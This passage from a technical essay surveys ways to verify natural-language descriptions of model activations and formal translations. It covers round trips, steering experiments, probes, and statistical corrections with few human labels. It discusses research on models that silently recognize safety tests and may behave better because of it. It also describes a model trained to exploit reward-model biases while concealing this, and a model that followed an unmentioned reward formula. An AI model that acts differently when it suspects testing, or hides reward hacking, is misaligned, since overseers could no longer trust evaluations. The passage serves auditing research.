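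The benefit also depends on the judge. Amster and colleagues tried three other judges in the version where the judge also sees the specification. The two weaker ones gained the most over a plain single call. Depending on the language, GPT-5.6 Luna gained 18.6 to 25.2 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 6.2 to 27.5. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored at least 91.4% on every language in a plain single call, and with the list it came within a point of its round-trip score. Its single call with the list also beat Sonnet's best round trip on all four languages, so a better judge helped more than the extra step.

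### What hiding the requirement gains and loses

*Mathesis* (2025), a system for proving theorems stated in ordinary language, had produced the opposite result. Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Mathesis*, used DeepSeek-V3 to check Lean versions of problems from China's university entrance exam, and compared its verdicts with human labels:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
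| Judge sees both sides | 73% | 100% | 0.85 |
| Round trip | 93% | 50% | 0.65 |
| LeanScorer | 94% | 89% | 0.92 |

F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, so a low value of either lowers the score. The paper isn't consistent about which class it counts as positive, but its remarks on LeanScorer's false positives imply that a positive is a statement accepted as faithful. On that reading, the round trip rejected half of the faithful translations, but only 7% of the translations it accepted were unfaithful, compared with 27% for the judge who saw both sides. Despite its lower F1, the round trip may therefore be the better filter when accepting an unfaithful translation is worse than rejecting a faithful one.

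The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the reversal. The errors in *Mathesis* came from models' attempts at correct translation, while those in claimcheck's benchmark were introduced deliberately. Among the faulty Isabelle statements, 92% are plain negations of the correct one, which Amster and colleagues call the easiest defect to catch. They also told their describer to ignore structure that doesn't affect meaning, such as double negations, which probably makes the round trip less likely to reject a faithful statement over its wording.

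Hiding the requirement from the describer helps when the requirement would bias its reading. A model that has just read "remove the front element" is more likely to interpret the specification that way. When Amster and colleagues showed the requirement to claimcheck's describer, the share of faulty pairs that claimcheck caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points, while it accepted at least as many faithful pairs.

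The drawback is that, without seeing the problem, the describer has no basis for judging which details matter. One faulty Lean statement in *Mathesis* sums the terms of a sequence from index 0 to $n-1$, although the problem starts counting at 1. A describer could fairly call this "the sum of the first $n$ terms", the same words the problem uses, and the English would then not show the error. If the describer had seen the problem, it would have had a reason to check where the counting starts.

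A judge that sees only the two English texts can't recover such a detail or tell whether the describer has misread the specification. Showing claimcheck's judge the specification lowered its average because it rejected more faithful pairs, but the figures for Lean, Isabelle and Rocq imply that it also caught more faulty ones.

LeanScorer, the best method in *Mathesis*, uses one model to split the problem into premises and conclusions and another to compare each of these directly with the formal statement. A single major inconsistency brings the score to zero. LeanScorer still occasionally passed formal statements that listed the right conditions but asked only for a proof of "True", which is trivial.

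### When a program does the comparing

If a loop starts and ends with a formal object, a program can compare the two exactly. Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, built such a loop for financial compliance. Verification software produces a *certificate*, such as a list of the steps by which a workflow can get from identity verification to a particular later stage. One small network explains the certificate in English, and a second rebuilds it from the explanation. A symbolic verifier then extracts the sets of facts $\mathcal{F}(C)$ and $\mathcal{F}(C')$ from the original and the rebuilt certificate and calculates

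$$\mathrm{soundness} = \frac{|\mathcal{F}(C)\cap\mathcal{F}(C')|}{|\mathcal{F}(C')|}, \qquad \mathrm{coverage} = \frac{|\mathcal{F}(C)\cap\mathcal{F}(C')|}{|\mathcal{F}(C)|}$$

An explanation counts as sound only if the rebuilt certificate contains no wrong fact. By this measure, 90.0% of explanations for 420 test certificates were sound, compared with 76.1% for the best of 16 pairs of large language models.

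Only the comparison between the certificates is exact. One network writes the explanation and another interprets it, and both can make mistakes. When the second network read reference explanations written from templates, it got 3.6% of the certificates wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that at least 90.0% of the explanations are faithful. This follows if the second network's mistakes can only make good explanations look bad, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out that it also rebuilds the right certificate from wrong or ambiguous explanations.

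The verifier also checks only what fits into a certificate. If an explanation added that a step exists because of a certain law, the certificate would have no place for that claim. The second network could drop it, and the claim would pass unchecked, as the sentence about the pharmacy did.

Selection also accounts for much of the 90.0%. The system's best single setting gave 61.7%. For half of the certificate types, the final version produces explanations with 37 settings and keeps the one whose rebuilt certificate has the highest coverage. So the same second network helps pick the explanations and score them. Rodriguez and colleagues didn't make a comparable selection among many attempts for the large language models, citing the cost.

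The two networks trained together, so they could have developed a private code. To test this, the researchers altered the explanations before the second network read them. Shuffling the words cut soundness from 61.7% to 6.2%, and replacing them at random cut it to zero. This shows that the second network uses the words, but the same changes would also break a code that gave ordinary words private meanings. The design protects better against such a code, because the first network copies the names of steps directly from the certificate and learned its English from reference explanations.

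In another version of the test, the researchers swapped two step names in each explanation, and 17.1% of the altered explanations still counted as sound. Some certificates list steps in no particular order, so a swap may leave the explanation true. The rest of these would be false explanations that passed an exact comparison, and the paper doesn't report how many there were.

With large language models, an exact comparison doesn't remove the advantage of a shared model either. Rodriguez and colleagues tried every pairing of four models as describer and generator. Each describer scored highest when the same model rebuilt the certificate, and same-model pairs averaged 73.7%, against 69.7% for mixed pairs. The models had not been trained together on the task. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that each model has its own conventions for explaining things, which other models don't always interpret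 correctly.

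## Which independent checks close which gap

A round trip leaves several properties of a description unproved, and no single test covers them all. Each needs an independent check, meaning a test whose errors have different causes from the description's errors. If two models wrongly treat `round` as rounding halves up, a third may make the same mistake, but running `round(2.5)` returns 2 regardless of what any model has learned.

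| What the round trip leaves unproved | Test | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The generator uses the description | Floor: swap in the description of an unrelated source | Which parts it uses |
| The words have their ordinary meaning | Paraphrase the description, or give it to a reader from outside the pair | Whether the claims are true |
| Each claim is true | Flip single claims and check them against the source, and have a reader choose between true claims and close rivals | Claims whose truth nobody knows |
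| Describer and checker don't share an error | Use different evidence: run the program, read the records, search the training data | Errors in that evidence |
| A state does what the description claims | Intervene: change the state and see whether behavior changes as predicted | Other descriptions that predict the same change |
| The result holds beyond the chosen cases | Draw new cases at random | Cases from other populations |

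In one of Anthropic's audits, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian well before the reply began. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data. The describer didn't write those examples, so they support the explanation much better than a second model's agreement would have.

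### Editing a description to change behavior

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether a described state affects behavior by editing descriptions and using the edits to steer the model. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model's second line ended in "rabbit". The description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme before writing the second line.

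The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The generator $G$ turned the original description $z$ and the edited one $z'$ into activations, and the researchers added the difference to the model's real activation $h$ at the line break:

$$h \;\to\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}, \qquad \Delta = G(z') - G(z)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength. One steered completion was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

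The steering worked only about half the time. At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared, but fewer than 80% of completions ended in "mouse" or "house", and some were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement, made at the layer where earlier work had located the planning, consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5. A failed intervention doesn't refute a description, because it may have changed the wrong layer or only part of the plan.

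The successes may simply show that the added vector makes the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the result. Odd answers increased more than they did with a random vector, even though the edit didn't tell the model to choose an odd number. However, the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt and didn't appear on Anthropic's public interface.

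*VERS* (2026) reports similar effects on a model's written reasoning. Editing a description to express doubt raised the share of next paragraphs that opened with doubt from 8.8% to 35.1%. At points where the model had been about to doubt itself, the opposite edit lowered the share from 96.5% to 74.2%. Random vectors of the same length had neither effect, so general disruption doesn't explain the results.

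These experiments show that the generator can turn words into vectors with the expected effects. They are weaker evidence that the original description was true, because the generator might produce a similar reward-to-penalty vector from any text that mentions a reward. Researchers could check this by making the same edit in the description of an unrelated activation. If the resulting vector steers the model equally well, the experiment shows how the words affect the model, but not what the original activation contained.

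It also matters whether the model computes from the changed state or is only pushed toward one output. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) distinguishes the two using models that track a running state under known rules. Suppose the visible text shows 3, and researchers change the internal representation to 5. A model that computes from the new state writes 7 if the next step is "add 2" and 10 if it is "double". A push toward one answer couldn't produce both. The models' continuations followed the edited state and changed correctly with the next operation. But the paper warns that steering can also change behavior without the model computing from the edited state.

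### Does the model suspect a test?

Models can sometimes recognize a safety test and may behave better because of it, so testers want to know when a model suspects a test without mentioning it. Nobody can observe the suspicion directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed conditions that should raise or lower it, and checked whether the descriptions changed accordingly. They took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's transcripts and flagged the transcript if a grader found test awareness in any of the 50 descriptions. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. They tried three manipulations:

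- They compared 16 evaluations with real use. The method flagged 2 of 50 real coding transcripts, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of the evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test.
- They steered the model's activations toward or away from a direction for "undergoing testing". The share of flagged transcripts rose and fell as predicted on all six evaluations.
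- They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. For example, an exam question in chemistry became a message from someone working in a lab. The share fell or stayed the same every time, though several of the differences were within noise.

The share itself means little because it depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. If a describer wrongly mentions a test at one token in 1,000, sampling 50 tokens flags about 5% of transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measure only for comparisons. In their blackmail test, it detected less awareness than the model expressed openly. The steering result is less informative than the other two because the describer may simply have read the vector the researchers added.

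### From a tracked difference to a belief

Šekrst and Geld accept that some state in the model differs between tests and ordinary use, but object that nothing identifies it as a belief about being tested. A state that represents how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, would respond to all three manipulations in the same way. They make a similar point about the reward experiment, where the steered state could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency toward certain answers.

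There is good evidence that format can mislead such measurements. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained linear probes on activations from Llama-3.1-8B to separate test prompts from real requests. Real requests usually look like chat and test prompts usually look like exams, so Devbunova also had a model rewrite real requests as exam questions, and took casual-looking test items from a dialogue dataset. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation:

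| Probe's training data | Test items, exam format | Test items, casual | Real requests, casual | Real requests, exam format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam-style tests and casual requests only | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The probe with the usual training had learned to recognize the format. Training on all four groups apparently fixed this, but the 100% result is suspicious. The casual test items are opening lines of dialogues, which contain little that could reveal a test, so the probe may have learned to recognize the dataset.

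Models' own judgments have the same weakness. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested open models on Devbunova's prompts. Gemma 2 9B had scored 0.676 at recognizing tests among ordinary transcripts, where guessing gives 0.5. On Devbunova's prompts it scored 0.508.

Even perfectly separating a request's format from its origin wouldn't establish what a model believes. A model that receives a real request written as an exam question might reasonably conclude that it is being tested. A description that mentions a test would then correctly report what the model believes, even though that belief is wrong.

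A better contrast would keep the question the same and change what the model knows about it. Researchers could put an exam question after background material that suggests either a test or a paying customer, then do the same with a chat version of the question. The description should change with the background in both formats if it reports a belief, and with the wording of the question if it reflects format.

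A belief should also have different effects depending on what else the model has learned. Suppose the model learns that testers reward short answers and customers want long ones. Steering it toward "this is a test" should then shorten its answers. If it learns the reverse, the same steering should lengthen them. A vector that only makes the model terse would shorten them in both cases. If a state passed both tests, it would be fair to call it a belief about testing, at least in the sense that the model uses it as one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran neither test.

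### Planting the answer

Researchers can also build a fact into a model and check whether the descriptions reveal it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden objective they knew. Its training documents described an invented Oxford paper on 52 biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model then learned to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the root cause, which was that the model knew of these biases and was exploiting them.

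Agents that could read the descriptions could find the root cause without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and found descriptions of this as a known reward model bias.

The descriptions did not significantly increase the number of individual biases the agents found. They helped agents that could search all the training data; these agents mostly looked in its later stages. They added nothing when agents could search only the first stage, which contained the documents about the Oxford paper, because the agents found the answer there almost immediately. Describers trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models.

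The answer may also have come from the describer's weights rather than the activations. The describer started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights contained knowledge of the Oxford paper. An auditor may not care, since they learn the secret either way, but this makes the audit weaker evidence about what the activations contained.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this problem. Its target models had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it, while the describers were trained only on the original models. At positions where the text was identical for every secret, the descriptions named the right word 12% to 25% of the time and another model's secret word at most 2.8% of the time, a difference that could only have come from the activations.

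Without such a floor, hits can mislead. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the word "book" appeared in 40% of one model's descriptions for secrets other than "book", so finding "book" in a description is weak evidence that it is the secret.

Unlike a secret word, which stays the same in every conversation, a model's suspicion that it is being tested comes and goes. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognizes a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. Linear probes, Activation Oracles and a method that translates activations into likely words all failed to predict the symbol reliably from earlier activations.

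However, the symbol is an imperfect label. The model used it on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 5.0% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench safety test. Training had also reinforced the symbol on benchmark items and discouraged it on ordinary chats, so Šekrst and Geld's objection applies here too, because § could partly mean "this looks like an exam". But stating in the system prompt that the interaction was an evaluation raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3%, so the symbol doesn't depend on format alone.

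Researchers can establish some facts about a model's reasoning by running the model again, without planting them. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave Qwen3-8B questions with a wrong answer marked as correct. When the model answered wrongly, they removed the mark to see whether it had influenced the answer. Using only the description, a judge tried to determine whether it had. The judge's performance didn't improve after the first 100 of 500 training steps. Denamganaï ran a similar test with hints on two other models. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

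Bazzani and Mossing also found that after those first 100 training steps, the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written and how the model might have solved a math problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. The version with the best round-trip score may therefore be worse for auditing than an earlier one.

### Where no independent truth exists

Planted facts show what a method can detect in models prepared for the test. When a description attributes a hidden goal or an unspoken suspicion to a released model, there is no known answer to check it against. Šekrst and Geld point out that people most want descriptions in these cases.

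A researcher can still make the weaker claim that the descriptions mention testing more often in one set of transcripts than in another, and that steering with an edited description changes the model's behavior as predicted. She can also report how often the method found planted facts in similar models. Šekrst and Geld also recommend separating claims that identify a state from claims about what it does, and marking the second kind as hypotheses until they have passed an intervention test. They would treat the error rate on checkable claims as a minimum for uncheckable ones, which is sensible, though they concede that nothing guarantees the two rates are the same.

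Some labels have no truth beyond people's judgment. If careful readers disagree about whether an email is "angry but polite", or whether an answer follows an ambiguous rule in a constitution, a developer can report how many readers chose each label but can't call one label correct.

### Correcting a cheap score with a few labels

Where people can recognize the truth but can't check every case, they can label a random sample and use it to correct the cheap score. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method. Let $f$ be the cheap score, and let $y$ be the human label. With $N$ unlabeled cases $\tilde x_i$ and $n$ labeled cases $x_j$, the corrected average is

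$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(f(x_j) - y_j\big)$$

The second term estimates how much the cheap score overstates the truth.

Suppose the hospital runs 10,000 code summaries through a round trip, and 88% pass. A programmer who knows the system checks another 200, drawn at random:

| | Every statement true | Some statement false |
|---|---|---|
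| Passed the round trip | 150 | 30 |
| Failed the round trip | 6 | 14 |

In this sample, 90% passed but only 78% were entirely true, so the round trip overstates the truth by 12 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 88 − 12 = 76%. Its 95% interval is

$$0.76 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{f-y}}{n} + \frac{\hat\sigma^2_f}{N}} = 0.76 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.1656}{200} + \frac{0.1056}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.76 \pm 0.057$$

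or about 70% to 82%. The 200 labels alone would have given 78%, also plus or minus 5.7 points. The 10,000 round trips hardly narrowed the interval, because passing says little about whether a summary is true.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human labels the combined data are worth when a refined version of the method gives weak scores less weight:

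$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\,(1 - n/N)}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of cases, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the automated score and the human labels. In the hospital's sample, $\rho^2$ is 0.15, so combining the score with the 200 labels gives an estimate about as precise as 234 labels would give alone. With a $\rho^2$ of 0.6, the equivalent would be about 485 labels. Arawjo recommends a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4, considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using, and advises labeling at least 30 cases per condition. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare this approach with corrections based on a judge's error rates, and derive conditions under which it is more precise.

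The correction is needed even when the agreement rate is high. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, uncorrected scores produced the most false findings when agreement between judge and humans was around 0.80 to 0.90. A judge can agree closely with people and still slightly favor one group of texts, and with thousands of scores that slight bias looks like a real difference.

A different calculation applies when a reviewer finds no errors at all. If a share $\pi$ of passing descriptions is false, the chance of finding none in $n$ random passes is $(1-\pi)^n$. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* sets this equal to 0.05 to get an upper limit with 95% confidence:

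$$\pi_u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 200 passes, the limit is 1.49%. The *rule of three*, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for samples above 30, approximates it as $3/n$, or 1.5%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 passes without an error.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and that the reviewer catches every error. Two hundred claims from ten summaries are not 200 independent cases. If the reviewer misses half of the errors, the limit roughly doubles to 3%. If the reviewer catches every error but finds one among the 200, the limit is instead about 2.35%.

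### Checking one claim, from cheap to expensive

Suppose a model tells a nurse not to give another dose of paracetamol. A description of its activation just before the answer includes the claim that the model is refusing because the patient has reached the daily limit. The steps are ordered roughly from least to most effort, and each includes the strongest claim a researcher may report if the description passes.

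1. Rebuild the activation from this description and from the description of an unrelated conversation. If the right description does clearly better, she may report that it carries information about the activation.
2. Paraphrase the description and give it to a generator that didn't train with the describer. If the reconstruction holds up, she may add that an outside reader can use the information.
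3. Change "has reached the daily limit" to "is well below the daily limit" and leave everything else alone. If the reconstruction gets worse, it depends on this claim, which may still be false. If nothing changes, the round trip doesn't support the claim, and she should list it as an untested hypothesis.
4. Read the patient's record in the conversation. If it shows 4,000 milligrams, she may report that the patient had reached the limit, but not that this caused the refusal.
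5. Change the dose in the prompt to 1,000 milligrams and sample many answers. Then restore the dose and change the patient's age. If only the dose matters, she may report that the refusal depends on the dose. This result concerns the model's behavior and doesn't show that the activation represents the limit.
6. Steer the model with the edit from step 3. As controls, use a random vector of the same length and the same edit in an unrelated description. Also ask how much more paracetamol the patient may have today. If both answers change as predicted and the controls have no such effect, she may report that a state at this point affects the model's answers in the way the description implies.
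7. Plant a limit of 3,000 milligrams in a copy of the model but not in the describer, as suggested earlier. If the descriptions give the new limit, she may report how often they do so, alongside the rate for the original model.
8. Draw 200 refusals at random from ordinary use, and repeat step 5 for the reason that each description gives. If all 200 reasons hold up, she may report with 95% confidence that at most about 1.5% of such reasons are wrong about what the refusal depends on. If some fail, she should report the error rate with its interval.
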